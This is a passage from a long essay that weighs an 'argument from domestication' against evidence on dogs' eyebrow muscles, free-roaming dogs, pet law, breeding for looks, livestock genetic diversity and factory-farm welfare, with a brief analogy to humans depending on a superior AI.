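Later results are mixed. In *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*, Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017) again found that the spray increased gazing, this time in Japanese breeds. But the editorial *Oxytocin and Social Behaviour in Dogs and Other (Self-)Domesticated Species* warns that the field seems biased towards positive results, and describes a study in which dogs given oxytocin sought less contact with their owners.

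### The eyebrow muscle

Dogs can raise their inner eyebrows, which makes their eyes look larger and their expression resemble a sad person's. Bridget Waller and colleagues found in 2013 that shelter dogs that did this more often were adopted sooner. To investigate whether domestication had produced the movement, Kaminski, Waller and colleagues dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves for *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (2019). The muscle that lifts the inner eyebrow was well developed in the dogs, but the wolves had only a few fibres or a tendon.

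Kaminski and colleagues also had a stranger film 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for two minutes each. The dogs raised their eyebrows a median of ten times and the wolves twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements. The researchers concluded that people had favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows, probably without realising it.

Since then, other anatomists have found the muscle in wild relatives of the dog. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too*, dissected ten coyotes and found it well developed. de Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, found it in all 12 animals they examined from four South American species, whose ancestors split from those of wolves and dogs 9 to 10 million years ago. The simplest explanation is that the muscle existed before people domesticated dogs, and that grey wolves lost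 most of it. People may have helped dogs keep it.

The movement may not be a signal to people. Annika Bremhorst and colleagues found that dogs made it more often when no human was present, and that it nearly always came with an eye movement.

Waller's shelter result does not depend on where the muscle came from. People seem to prefer dogs that look at them this way. But shelters commonly neuter the dogs they rehome, and a neutered dog cannot pass the trait on.

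### Free-roaming dogs

Most dogs don't live as pets do in rich countries. Lord and colleagues estimate that 76 to 83 percent live outside direct human control. The estimate is rough because it is based on where dogs live, not on a survey of how they live. About 17 to 24 percent of dogs are in rich countries, where owners usually control their breeding, and the estimate treats nearly all the others as breeding freely. Many of those others have owners. In much of Africa and Asia, a household will feed a dog scraps and let it wander. A 2024 survey sponsored by the pet-food company Mars used a narrower category, estimating that there were 362 million homeless dogs and cats in 20 countries.

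Free-roaming dogs live mainly on human food waste. Tancredi and Cardinali (2023), in *Being a Dog*, note that mothers raise their pups mostly alone, whereas a whole wolf pack helps raise its pups. Manabi Paul and colleagues followed 364 pups from 95 litters in West Bengal, India, and only 19 percent survived to breeding age, at about seven months. People caused 63 percent of the deaths, for example by running pups over, beating them or taking them away. Serpell reports that many free-roaming populations could barely keep up their numbers if abandoned or straying pets didn't join them.

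The typical dog seems to have a life closer to a city pigeon's than to a lapdog's, although the West Bengal evidence covers only one place and wild carnivores also lose many of their young. Some people feed it, others chase it away, and its treatment can change quickly. In August 2025 India's Supreme Court ordered the authorities to remove all stray dogs from the streets of Delhi. Eleven days later, after protests, it allowed most of them to return once vets had neutered and vaccinated them. A 2024 Turkish law requires towns to round up the country's strays, perhaps 4 million dogs, and allows towns to kill those that are dangerous or incurably ill.

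### The terms on which people keep pets

In nearly every country the law treats a pet as property. Since 1990, Germany's civil code has stated that animals are not things, but it still applies the rules for things to them unless another law provides otherwise. In most of the United States an owner can legally have a healthy dog euthanized.

A Texas case shows what it means for a dog to be legal property. In 2009 the city pound in Fort Worth picked up Avery, a dog who had escaped from his family's garden. The family found him there but didn't have enough cash for the fee. The pound tagged his cage to hold him for them, but a worker killed him by mistake before they returned. In 2013 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the family could not recover damages for the loss of his companionship, because the law values a dog as it values other property. Some courts have begun to make exceptions. In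 2025 a New York judge allowed a woman to claim for the distress of seeing a car kill the dog she was walking, ruling that the dog counted as immediate family.

Owners also decide whether a pet will ever mate. In records from a large chain of American veterinary hospitals, vets had neutered 64 percent of dogs and 82 percent of cats. Norwegian law allows the operation only where there is a specific reason. Neutering prevents unwanted litters and some diseases, but it also ends the animal's sexual life and any chance of raising young. Many pets spend most of the day indoors, often alone. Keeping a cat inside protects it from cars and stops it from killing birds, but also prevents most of what a cat does when it is free to roam.

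An owner can also give the animal up. The database Shelter Animals Count estimates that American shelters took in about 5.8 million dogs and cats in 2024, and that owners had handed in roughly three in ten of them. About 4.2 million found new homes, and shelters killed about 607,000. The Humane Society of the United States put the number killed in 1973 at 13.5 million, or about a fifth of the country's dogs and cats. Andrew Rowan and Tamara Kartal credit much of the fall to neutering, which meant fewer unwanted pets were born.

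### Breeding for looks

People like flat faces and large eyes, perhaps because they resemble a baby's, so breeders have selected dogs for them. In 2022 the French bulldog became the most registered breed in the United States. Breeding has shortened the skulls of flat-faced dogs much more than their tongues and palates, which can block the airway. Dan O'Neill and colleagues compared the veterinary records of 4,308 British pugs with those of about 22,000 other dogs and found that pugs had 54 times the odds of being diagnosed with the resulting breathing disorder. In a survey of British breeders, vets had delivered 86 percent of bulldog litters by caesarean section.

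Flat-faced dogs also die younger. In 2024, Kirsten McMillan and colleagues studied records of 584,734 British dogs and found a median lifespan of 11.2 years for flat-faced breeds, against 12.8 for breeds with medium-length muzzles. The median for French bulldogs was 9.8. An earlier estimate of the French bulldog's life expectancy, 4.5 years, is probably far too low. The breed had become popular so recently that few of its members had had time to grow old, so most recorded deaths were of young dogs. Purebred dogs lived slightly longer than crossbreeds in McMillan's data, which suggests that the harm comes more from particular body shapes than from pedigree breeding in general.

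People can love these dogs and still keep buying breeds that struggle to breathe. Rowena Packer and colleagues surveyed 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs. A fifth of the dogs had already had surgery for a problem related to their shape, yet only 7 percent of the owners thought their dog was less healthy than normal for its breed. In a later survey by the same group, 93 percent of owners said they would probably choose the breed again.

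Some governments have restricted breeding that harms animals' health. In 2019 the Netherlands began enforcing a ban on breeding dogs whose muzzle is less than a third as long as the skull. Norway's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that breeding Cavalier King Charles spaniels broke the animal welfare law because of the breed's inherited heart and brain disorders, but it let bulldog breeding continue. In November 2025 European Union negotiators agreed on the EU's first common rules for breeding dogs and cats, which restrict breeding for extreme traits that harm health.

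### Is the arrangement good for the animals?

The philosopher Tzachi Zamir defends pet-keeping in *Ethics and the Beast* (2007), arguing that a well-kept dog or cat gets a safe and comfortable life in return for limits on its freedom, many of which are for its own good. The survival figures offer limited support for this view. A British dog can expect to live about 12 years, while most of the pups in West Bengal died within months.

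The bioethicist Jessica Pierce gives a strong reply in *Run, Spot, Run* (2016), arguing that even adored pets are often bored and lonely. Packer's surveys also show that owners are poor judges of their own animals' welfare. Zamir's defence covers only pets that live well, and nobody knows how many do.

Gary Francione, a US law professor, would end pet-keeping altogether. In *The Case Against Pets* (2016), he and Anna Charlton, who live with rescued dogs, argue that people should care for the domesticated animals that exist now but breed no more. They object that an owner's property rights will nearly always outweigh the animal's interests, a problem that legal reform could in principle fix. They also object, whatever the law, to the way people have bred these animals to be compliant and to depend on humans for food, company and even the chance to go outside. Francione thinks it is wrong to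 create such a being, however kindly people then treat it.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka answer in *Zoopolis* (2011) that dependence is not a disgrace. Everyone depends on others as a child, and most people do again in illness or old age. They also think Francione draws the wrong lesson from past injustice, since the remedy for slavery was to make the freed people citizens, not to prevent them from having descendants. They add that ending domesticated species would mean sterilising or confining every animal, which is itself a serious interference. Francione and Charlton reply that children normally become independent, whereas dogs never do.

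Donaldson and Kymlicka would make domesticated animals co-citizens of the societies they live in, because people brought them into those societies and bred them for life there. The animals would have rights to residence, health care, police protection and the use of public spaces, and governments would consider their interests when making decisions. They could do work they enjoyed, such as herding, but people could not kill them for food. Because a dog can't vote, Donaldson and Kymlicka rely on dependent agency, an idea from disability theory. Someone who knows an animal well learns its preferences from its behaviour and acts on them.

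Even if dogs were citizens, humans would still hold all the power. They would interpret what the dogs wanted and decide how many dogs there should be. A dog cannot object that its trustee has misunderstood it, though a human kept as a pet could. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that people with severe intellectual disabilities are in much the same position, and that citizenship still gives them claims that others must honour. That is true, but the people who write the rules for disabled citizens know that they or their children may one day need those rules, and they have no such stake in the rules for dogs.

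## What counts as success for a species

The last known aurochs, the wild ox from which cattle descend, died in a Polish forest in 1627. Cattle numbered about 1.55 billion in 2022, according to *Genomic diversity and population structure analysis of four geographically distinct Holstein cattle*. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether this history is a triumph or a disaster, because "thriving" can mean several things.

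Biologists can measure a species' success in at least five ways: the number of living individuals, their combined weight, whether the lineage has any living descendants, the population's genetic diversity, and whether it can live without its host, the species whose food, shelter or care it relies on. Genetic diversity is the variety of gene versions that members of the population carry, and it affects whether some of them could withstand a new disease. A sixth measure, how well the individual animals live, is probably the one people would care about most in their own case.

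### Three domesticated animals and their wild relatives

| Measure | Cattle and aurochs | Chickens and red junglefowl | Dogs and wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Cattle | Chickens | Dogs |
| Total weight | Cattle | Chickens | Dogs |
| Survival of the lineage | Only cattle survive | Both survive, but junglefowl are mixing with chickens | Both survive |
| Genetic diversity | Probably the aurochs | Junglefowl over commercial chickens, less clearly over village ones | Wolves over any single breed of dog |
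| Ability to live without people | Aurochs, and some cattle | Junglefowl, and a few chickens | Wolves, and dingoes among dogs |

In every pair, the domesticated animals exceed their wild relatives in number and total weight. Common estimates put the world's wolves at 200,000 to 250,000, or one for every four or five thousand dogs. Nobody has a good count of red junglefowl, but there are well over 20 billion chickens.

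Junglefowl still live across much of south and southeast Asia, where they mate with chickens near villages. Meng Yue Wu and colleagues (2023) compared the genomes of living junglefowl with those of birds collected about a century ago and found that modern wild populations had around 20 to 50 percent chicken ancestry. If the mixing continues, junglefowl could disappear as a distinct population while birds that look much like them keep living in the forest.

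Dependence on people varies within a species. In 1871 a settler left about five cattle on Amsterdam Island, in the southern Indian Ocean. With no predators and hardly any help from people, their descendants numbered about 2,000 by the late 1980s. The French authorities killed the last of them in 2010 to protect the island's native plants and birds. The herd could live without human care, but its survival still depended on people's willingness to leave it alive.

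### Whether the wild ancestor counts

Zoologists disagree about whether cattle and aurochs belong to one species. If they do, the species never died out and is now more numerous than ever. If they are separate species, cattle multiplied while people and their herds took over the aurochs' land.

Ancestry doesn't give a clear answer either. Lord and colleagues point out that a surviving wild population has kept evolving for as long as the domestic one. Living wolves and junglefowl are therefore relatives of dogs and chickens, not their ancestors. The aurochs that died in Poland was also a relative, because European cattle descend mainly from aurochs that people captured in the Near East more than 10,000 years ago. In 2012, Ruth Bollongino and colleagues used ancient DNA to estimate that only about 80 females founded that stock.

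People have kept pigs in Europe ever since the first ones arrived, but today's pigs there have almost no ancestry from those first animals. The first pigs came from Near Eastern wild boar, and their descendants interbred so much with European boar that they lost virtually all of their Near Eastern ancestry. In the nineteenth century, breeders brought in East Asian pigs, which now account for more than 30 percent of the ancestry of most commercial pigs.

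The wild ancestor should count if the question is how a population fares once a dominant agent appears. When people began keeping cattle, that population was every aurochs from western Europe to China. A small captive group multiplied enormously. Hunters and farmers slowly eliminated nearly all the rest, although some wild animals bred with cattle first. Step 1 of the argument from domestication, that some species have multiplied greatly under human dominance, remains true of the aurochs and its descendants combined. But most of the aurochs alive then belonged to populations that died out. Wolves have had a similar history. A few wolves were the ancestors of today's nearly one billion dogs, while people exterminated wolves in Britain, Japan and most of the United States.

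### Ten bulls and a million cows

A herd of a million cattle can lose genetic diversity as fast as a herd of 40. Biologists describe this with the effective population size, *N*e, which is the size of an idealised breeding population that would lose diversity as fast as the real one does. If the real population differs from the ideal only in having unequal numbers of breeding males (*N*m) and females (*N*f), the formula is:

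*N*e = 4*N*m*N*f / (*N*m + *N*f)

For ten bulls and a million cows, this gives:

4 × 10 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,010 ≈ 40

The result is so low because every calf has a father, so half of the genes in each generation come from the ten bulls. For two copies of a gene taken from different calves, the chance that both came from fathers is 1/4, and the chance that the two fathers were the same bull is 1/10, so the chance that both copies came from one bull is 1/40. The chance that they came from one cow is only 1 in 4 million. In an ideal population of *N* animals, the chance that two copies came from the same parent is 1/*N*, so this herd behaves like a population of 40. Ten more bulls would double the effective size to 80, while another million cows would barely change it.

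A population loses about 1/(2Nₑ) of its genetic diversity in each generation, where Nₑ is its effective size. At an effective size of 40, the loss is 1.25 percent per generation, which would leave just over half the original diversity after 50 generations.

The formula assumes a population of constant size, with no animals joining from outside and no overlap between generations. It also assumes that animals mate without regard to kinship, that every bull is equally likely to father any calf, and that nobody selects the parents for their traits. Dairy farming breaks nearly all of these assumptions. Breeders strongly favour the best bulls and then their sons, which lowers the effective size further.

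Researchers therefore often estimate effective population size (*N*e) from the rate at which inbreeding increases. *FnR*, which describes software for such calculations, gives the relation as *N*e = 1/(2Δ*F*), where Δ*F* is the rise in average inbreeding per generation.

### Holsteins and commercial chickens

The Holstein, the black-and-white dairy cow, lives in more than 150 countries. *Genomic diversity and population structure analysis of four geographically distinct Holstein cattle* cites effective population sizes of 49 to 127 for six countries, including the United States and Australia. *Effect of recent and ancient inbreeding on production and fertility traits* cites 43 to 66 for North America as a whole. From the nineteenth century onwards, breeders set up herdbooks, pedigree registers that closed breeds to outside animals. Before then, most cattle populations had effective sizes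 in the tens of thousands, according to *Genetic Diversity in the Italian Holstein Dairy Cattle*.

A breed can have far more animals than another without being much more diverse. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* reports effective sizes in France of 96 for the Holstein and 87 for the Normande, and gives each as a percentage of the breed's headcount. Those percentages imply about 3.2 million Holsteins and 400,000 Normandes, so the Holstein has eight times as many animals but almost the same effective size.

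Rodríguez-Ramilo, Fernández and colleagues (2015), in *Genome-Wide Estimates of Coancestry, Inbreeding and Effective Population Size*, attribute such low figures to intense and accurate selection. Selection became more accurate around 2010, when breeders began choosing bulls by their DNA. *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks* reports that the rate of inbreeding in the Dutch and Flemish Holstein programme then rose to between 1.8 and 2.8 percent per generation, depending on the measure. By the relation above, those rates correspond to an effective size of only 18 to 28.

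*Genomic relationships, diversity and admixture in the Lucerna breed of Colombia* cites an FAO recommendation of an effective population size of around 50. The Lucerna, a breed little known outside Colombia, has an effective size of 59, which is within the range for the North American Holstein.

Close relatives are more likely to carry the same harmful gene versions, so inbred calves more often inherit two copies of one. This lowers fertility and survival. Inbreeding doesn't always ruin a population, as the Amsterdam Island herd showed, and breeders can slow it. Around 2000, the Dutch and Flemish programme began limiting how much each bull contributed, and inbreeding fell for a time. Breeders can also cross Holsteins with other breeds, if those breeds still exist.

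*Use of high‐density SNP data to identify patterns of diversity* cites an effective population size of 50 to 200 for one line of meat chickens owned by the breeding company Aviagen. Companies cross several lines to produce the birds that farmers raise, so the figure does not describe all meat chickens.

Studies disagree about how genetically diverse commercial chickens are compared with other chickens. *The SYNBREED chicken diversity panel* cites an earlier finding that commercial lines have lost half of their ancestral diversity. It found little diversity in white egg-laying hens, but almost as much in broilers as in wild populations. *Genome-wide comparative analysis of variability and population structure* found that commercial broilers were less diverse than layers, and that both were less diverse than two native Turkish breeds. A broiler carried two different gene versions at about 25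 percent of the DNA sites tested, compared with 37 to 39 percent in the native birds. The studies sampled different stocks, and diversity probably varies a good deal between companies' lines.

The evidence on rare gene versions is more consistent. A small population loses these first, because the few animals that carry them may leave no offspring. *Genetics of adaptation in modern chicken* found a smaller proportion of them in commercial birds than in red junglefowl. *Artificial selection footprints in indigenous and commercial chicken genomes* found the same, and also that traditional breeds had even more than junglefowl. Many rare versions that alter proteins are slightly harmful, so losing some of them may benefit chickens. Others might have helped against a future disease, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

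### Breeds at risk

Much of the diversity missing from Holsteins or commercial hens survives in other breeds, many of which are rare. FAO's *Status and trends of animal genetic resources* (2024) lists 8,811 livestock breeds. Of these, 666 are extinct, 2,323 are at risk, and 52 percent are of unknown status because nobody has reported recent population figures.

FAO's *Indicator 2.5.2* gives newer figures, for 2025. Among breeds with a known status, 63 percent of local breeds (those found in only one country) are at risk, compared with 49 percent of breeds found in several countries. But FAO knows the status of only 51 percent of local breeds, and Europe reports on far more of its breeds than most regions do. In Europe, 83 percent of local breeds with a known status are at risk, compared with 28.5 percent in Africa, so the global figure may overstate the risk to local breeds whose status is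 unknown.

At least 315 breeds have died out since 2000, or about one a month. FAO concludes that the rate is rising, but older losses are poorly recorded, and countries have given no extinction date for 249 of the extinct breeds. Some of the pig and chicken breeds counted as extinct were industrial lines that companies stopped using.

Countries report that indiscriminate cross-breeding is the main cause of lost livestock diversity, according to FAO's *Genetic diversity of livestock can help feed a hotter, harsher world*. When farmers cross a local breed with a more productive one over many generations, the local breed disappears, but some of its genes survive in the crosses. This loss is less complete than the extinction of a species but harder to notice. Gene banks hold enough frozen material to recreate only about 4 percent of local breeds.

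### Fitness depends on rivals and surroundings

Biologists usually judge evolutionary success by relative fitness, which is how well a type survives and reproduces in a given environment compared with other types in the same population, rather than by headcount. A type can grow in number and still become a smaller share of the population if other types grow faster.

Suppose a district has 1,000 red cattle and 1,000 black ones. In each generation the red cattle double and the black ones triple. After five generations there are 32,000 red cattle, but there are 243,000 black ones, so the red share has fallen from half to 12 percent. If the district can't feed any more animals and the black cattle keep their advantage, the number of red cattle will start to fall, eventually to almost nothing. The Belgian Red, a breed raised for both milk and meat, is in a similar position now that Belgian farmers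 prefer more specialised cattle.

A change of environment can reverse which variety is fitter, as it did for wheat with tough ears. Breeders choose broiler lines that grow rapidly, but such growth would probably kill a bird in a forest. For the same reason, no single number shows that cattle are fitter than aurochs were. Cattle do better on farms, and farms now cover much of the land where aurochs used to live.

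Adapting to one environment can also make it harder to return to another. *Streptococcus thermophilus*, a bacterium used to make yoghurt, has lost genes it would need to live on sugars from sources other than milk. It would have to regain those genes to go back, whereas honeybees that depended on buildings only because people had felled their hollow trees could return to the forest if it grew again.

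### Living by another's decision

The size of a wild population is some evidence of its prospects. If animals are numerous in many places without human help, they are finding food, escaping predators and raising young under a range of conditions. The number of broiler chickens, however, mainly reflects how many eggs hatcheries choose to incubate. Farmers slaughter most of these birds within weeks of hatching, so if the hatcheries stopped, nearly all broilers would be gone in about two months.

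The difference comes largely from shared risk. Suppose a wild species lives in ten separate places, and each population has a one in ten chance of dying out this century, independently of the others. The chance that all ten die out is one in ten billion. Now suppose one host keeps every member of another species, which cannot live without it, and there is a one in a hundred chance that the host gives them up. That species is in far more danger, whether the host keeps a thousand of them or a billion.

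Wild populations share some risks, such as a warming climate, so their chances of survival are never fully independent. Humans are also not a single host, since many millions of farmers decide separately what to keep. A superior AI could be one decision-maker or many, and if it were one, humans who depended on it would have less of the protection that separate decisions give.

Every species depends on something, and living without people does not guarantee safety. Gourds and squashes once grew on ground that giant mammals had disturbed. After those animals died out, the plants could grow in clearings made by people. The dwarf stag beetle *Sclerostomulus nitidus* needs old rotting logs in forests that people have left alone, and it now lives on a single mountain. Lord and colleagues suggest that a species' relationship with human surroundings may help predict whether it is endangered. As humans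 shape more of the world, depending on them may be safer than needing to avoid them.

Humans have so far been a reliable host as well. None of the major livestock species has died out in some 10,000 years of farming. Unlike a forest, humans can also vaccinate animals, bring in fodder during a drought or freeze semen in case a breed fails. The *2026 conservation priority list* (2026) of the Livestock Conservancy, an American group that protects rare breeds, reports that no breed on the list has gone extinct in four decades. Fourteen have recovered enough to leave it in the last dozen years.

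This record is encouraging, but people wanted meat, milk, wool or eggs throughout those 10,000 years, so it is weak evidence of how a host treats a species it no longer needs. Horse numbers fell steeply where engines replaced horses. Rare breeds are a closer test because farmers often do stop wanting them, and hundreds have died out. The Conservancy's breeds survived because some people still valued them for other reasons, including their part in the nation's history and their resistance to disease.

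## How farm animals live, and whether existing is a benefit to them

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, nearly eleven for every person alive. The total, from FAO data in Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), was 1.85 percent higher than the year before, while the human population grew 0.87 percent. Most of the animals were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cattle combined.

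The true number of deaths is higher because some countries report incomplete figures and the FAO records fish by weight, not number. According to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*, the total also leaves out the male chicks that egg hatcheries kill.

These numbers strongly support step 1 of the argument from domestication, that some species have multiplied under human dominance. Step 3 requires that the animals do well, which depends on how they live before slaughter.

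### The share on factory farms

"Factory farm" has no agreed definition. The most widely used estimates come from the Sentience Institute, an American research group. For the United States, it used the farm census to count the animals on farms large enough for the Environmental Protection Agency to class them as concentrated feeding operations. Such farms confine their animals for at least 45 days a year. It estimates that 99 percent of American farm animals live on factory farms. The share is over 99.9 percent for meat chickens, 98.6 percent for pigs and 74.9 percent for cattle.

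Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) notes that the size thresholds count animals without measuring how much room each one has. A bullock that grazes for a year before going to a feedlot also falls into the same class as a hen that never goes outdoors.

The worldwide estimate is 74 percent, or about 23 billion of the 31 billion land animals on farms at any one time. This estimate is much weaker because it relies on Worldwatch Institute figures whose method the Sentience Institute itself calls unclear. Our World in Data considers three quarters reasonable, since most countries farm less intensively than the United States. That supports a figure below 99 percent, but not 74 percent in particular.

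### A broiler chicken

A broiler chicken hatches in an incubator and never meets its parents. Within a day or two it is in a barn with thousands of other chicks, on a floor covered with wood shavings or straw. European Union farms raise about 6 billion broilers a year and slaughter most of them at 28 to 42 days old, according to *Welfare of broilers on farm*, a review for the European Food Safety Authority (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023). These birds die very young, since chickens can live for several years.

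Broilers rarely live in cages, but they become crowded as they grow. EU law allows up to 42 kg of live birds per square metre on farms that meet certain conditions, according to *Slow-growing broilers are healthier and express more behavioural indicators of positive welfare*. At a slaughter weight of 2.2 kg, that is 19 birds per square metre, so each bird has less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper. Nielsen and colleagues recommended a maximum of 11 kg per square metre, or five birds. They asked experts at what density birds would develop more foot sores and walk less, and separately modelled how much space birds need to behave naturally.

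At the end, workers or machines catch the birds and load them into crates for the journey to the slaughterhouse. There, staff either stun them with gas or hang them by the legs and pass their heads through electrified water.

### A laying hen

Males of egg-laying breeds grow too slowly to be worth fattening, so they have no commercial use. Hatcheries sort the chicks by sex soon after they hatch and kill the males by gassing or grinding them. EU hatcheries kill about 330 million chicks a year this way, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026).

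Many laying hens have the tip of their beak removed with an infrared beam or a hot blade, because hens in large flocks can peck one another to death. They start laying at about 18 to 20 weeks and can produce more than 300 eggs a year, whereas a red junglefowl lays perhaps a dozen. Farmers usually send the hens to slaughter between 17 months and two years of age, when laying declines.

The EU banned bare cages in 2012 but still allows "enriched" cages with a nest, a perch and 750 square centimetres per hen, a little more than a sheet of A4. About 135 million hens, or 34.5 percent of the EU flock, lived in enriched cages in 2025. The American egg industry's guidelines permit bare wire cages with about 430 square centimetres per hen.

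Hens kept outside cages still often break bones. Ida Thøfner and colleagues examined 4,794 Danish hens at the end of their laying lives, from 40 flocks in several kinds of housing. In every flock, at least half the hens had a broken keel, the part of the breastbone that anchors the flight muscles.

### A breeding sow

A sow usually has her first litter at about a year old and then has more than two a year. Pregnancy lasts just under four months. On many American farms she spends it in a crate about 60 cm wide and 210 cm long, where she can stand up and lie down but not turn around. EU law allows such crates only for the first four weeks of pregnancy and then requires farmers to keep sows in groups.

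About a week before a sow gives birth, staff move her to a farrowing crate, which holds her in place beside her piglets. More than 90 percent of EU sows give birth in crates, according to a campaigner quoted in Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026). A free-living sow would leave her group and build a nest of grass and branches. Crated sows often paw and root at the bare floor instead.

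Farm workers commonly cut off piglets' tails and castrate the males without anaesthetic, according to Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*. The piglets are taken from their mother at three to four weeks, and she is usually pregnant again soon afterwards. Most farms send a sow to slaughter after a few years, when her litters shrink or she becomes lame. Her offspring go to slaughter at about six months.

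### What breeding for output does to the body

In a study published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta measured how far breeders have changed the meat chicken. The university keeps two older strains, one not selected for growth since 1957 and the other not since 1978. The team raised 180 chicks of each alongside 180 of a 2005 commercial strain, all on the same modern feed.

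| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Fastest daily growth | Feed per gram gained, first 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 23 g | 2.9 g |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 44 g | 1.9 g |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 104 g | 1.7 g |

The birds shared feed and housing, so the differences in weight are almost entirely genetic. (The 1957 birds spilled a lot of feed, which makes them look less efficient than they were.)

Breeders selected for weight, breast meat and low feed use because those traits made money. The rest of the body has not always kept up. Breast muscle has risen from 9 to 18 percent of body weight at five weeks, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. This moves the bird's weight forward, and Zuidhof's team noticed that the 2005 birds stood with their feet wider apart and their heads drawn back. More muscle also needs more oxygen, which strains the heart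 if the bird's lungs cannot take the extra blood. But rapid growth does not inevitably cause the circulation to fail, according to *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*.

Lameness is the best-documented harm. In 2008 Toby Knowles and colleagues reported on 51,000 British broilers from 176 flocks. At an average age of 40 days, more than 27 percent walked poorly and 3.3 percent could hardly walk. An earlier experiment by T. C. Danbury and colleagues suggests that lameness is painful. They offered birds two feeds, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds chose more of the drugged feed than birds that walked normally, and the lamest birds ate the most of it.

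The British survey is now old, and in 2012 researchers at the breeding company Aviagen reported that 25 years of selection for healthier legs had reduced deformities in its lines. But *Effects of strain and stocking density on leg health*, from 2024, still describes lameness as common in fast-growing birds, and attributes it to wet litter, poor lighting and crowding as well as genes.

The parents of broilers carry the same genes for growth but have to live for more than a year to breed. If they ate as much as they wanted, many would become too heavy to stay healthy and fertile, so farmers ration their feed. John Savory and colleagues found in 1993 that growing breeders on a commercial ration got only a quarter to a half of what they would have eaten freely. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* reports that such birds show signs of chronic hunger, including aggression and stress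 hormones, and that slower-growing strains need less rationing.

Nielsen and colleagues recommended limiting growth to 50 g a day. The 2005 strain averaged about 65 g a day over its first six weeks. Slower growth raises feed costs. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that a bird reaching 2.2 kg at 56 days would need 27 percent more feed energy than today's fast-growing birds.

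### Estimating time in pain

The Welfare Footprint Institute, founded by the researchers Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim, tries to express such harms in hours. It lists the injuries, diseases and frustrations that a typical animal faces in a given system. For each one, it estimates how many animals are affected, how long the condition lasts and how intense the pain is at each stage, in four grades: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. For any grade:

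hours per animal = share of animals affected × hours the condition lasts × share of that time spent at that grade

To take an invented example, suppose half the hens in a flock break a bone, each fracture hurts for 1,000 hours, and the pain is disabling for a tenth of that time. The average hen then has 50 hours of disabling pain from fractures (0.5 × 1,000 × 0.1).

The institute estimates that moving a hen from a bare cage to a cage-free barn prevents at least 275 hours of disabling pain and 2,313 hours of hurtful pain over her laying life. It also estimates that moving broilers from conventional farms to ones with slower-growing breeds and better housing would prevent about 33 hours of disabling pain per bird, with a range of 13 to 53. The estimate for hurtful pain was 79 hours prevented, but the range ran from 260 hours prevented to 99 hours added. Slower-growing birds live longer, so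 they have more time to be in pain.

The input most open to dispute in this method is the intensity of pain, which researchers have to infer from behaviour, injuries and the effect of painkillers. Nobody knows how many hours of annoying pain are as bad as one hour of disabling pain, so the institute does not combine the grades into a single score. The estimates also leave out pleasure, so they cannot show whether a life is good overall.

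### What indoor systems improve

Farmers adopted cages and barns to protect their animals as well as to save money. A barn protects birds from foxes, cold and rain, and reduces contact with wild birds that carry influenza. Cages separate hens from their droppings and stop an outbreak of pecking from spreading through a whole flock. Unfamiliar sows fight when they meet, and a sow in a pregnancy crate cannot be attacked. A farrowing crate makes a sow of 200 kg or more lie down slowly, so fewer piglets are crushed. A 2019 meta-analysis found that piglets were about 14 percent more likely to die in open pens than in crates.

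Some of these advantages shrink as farmers gain experience with other systems. Schuck-Paim and colleagues analysed deaths in 6,040 commercial hen flocks from 16 countries and found that mortality in cage-free barns had fallen over the years until it was no higher than in cages. Roland Weber and colleagues found that Swiss farms with open pens lost more piglets to crushing than farms with crates but fewer to other causes, so total losses were about the same.

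Farmers can also improve indoor housing without exposing animals to the weather. Nielsen and colleagues recommended giving broilers a covered veranda, and found evidence that daylight makes them more active.

### Cage law in 2026

Nearly 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition to ban cages, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a law by the end of 2023. It missed that deadline, and the organisers sued. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not giving a new timetable, though the ruling does not itself ban any cages.

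By then the Commission had promised proposals for hens and broilers by the end of 2026. A pig proposal, including a "transition from crates to pen systems", should follow by mid-2027, according to the British Agriculture Bureau's *EU publishes livestock strategy*. Under a leaked draft of the poultry law described by FarmingUK, egg farmers would have 12 years to give up existing cages, perhaps until 2040, and most hatcheries would have five years to stop killing male chicks. The Commission expects to present the law on 9 December. The draft could still change, and the European Parliament and national governments would have to agree to it.

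No US federal law sets housing standards for animals on farms. California's Proposition 12 and a similar Massachusetts law ban the sale of pork from farms that confine pregnant sows too tightly, wherever the farms are. California requires at least 24 square feet (2.2 square metres) per sow, compared with about 14 in a typical crate. Nine other states restrict the use of these crates, according to the Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a campaign fact sheet.

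The pork industry challenged Proposition 12 and lost in the Supreme Court in 2023. It then turned to Congress, arguing that state laws raise prices and hurt farmers, according to The New Lede's *Senate Farm Bill draft leaves out industry-backed provision* (2026). In April 2026 the House of Representatives voted 224 to 200 for a farm bill that would override such laws, but a Senate committee passed a version without the override in September, according to Amundson and Block (2026). Humane World for Animals has since announced the override's defeat in *Major victory* (2026).

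These laws show that people will accept some cost to treat farm animals better, although change is slow. Campaigners launched the European petition in 2018, and a hen hatched today will almost certainly die before any new ban takes effect.

### The logic of the larder

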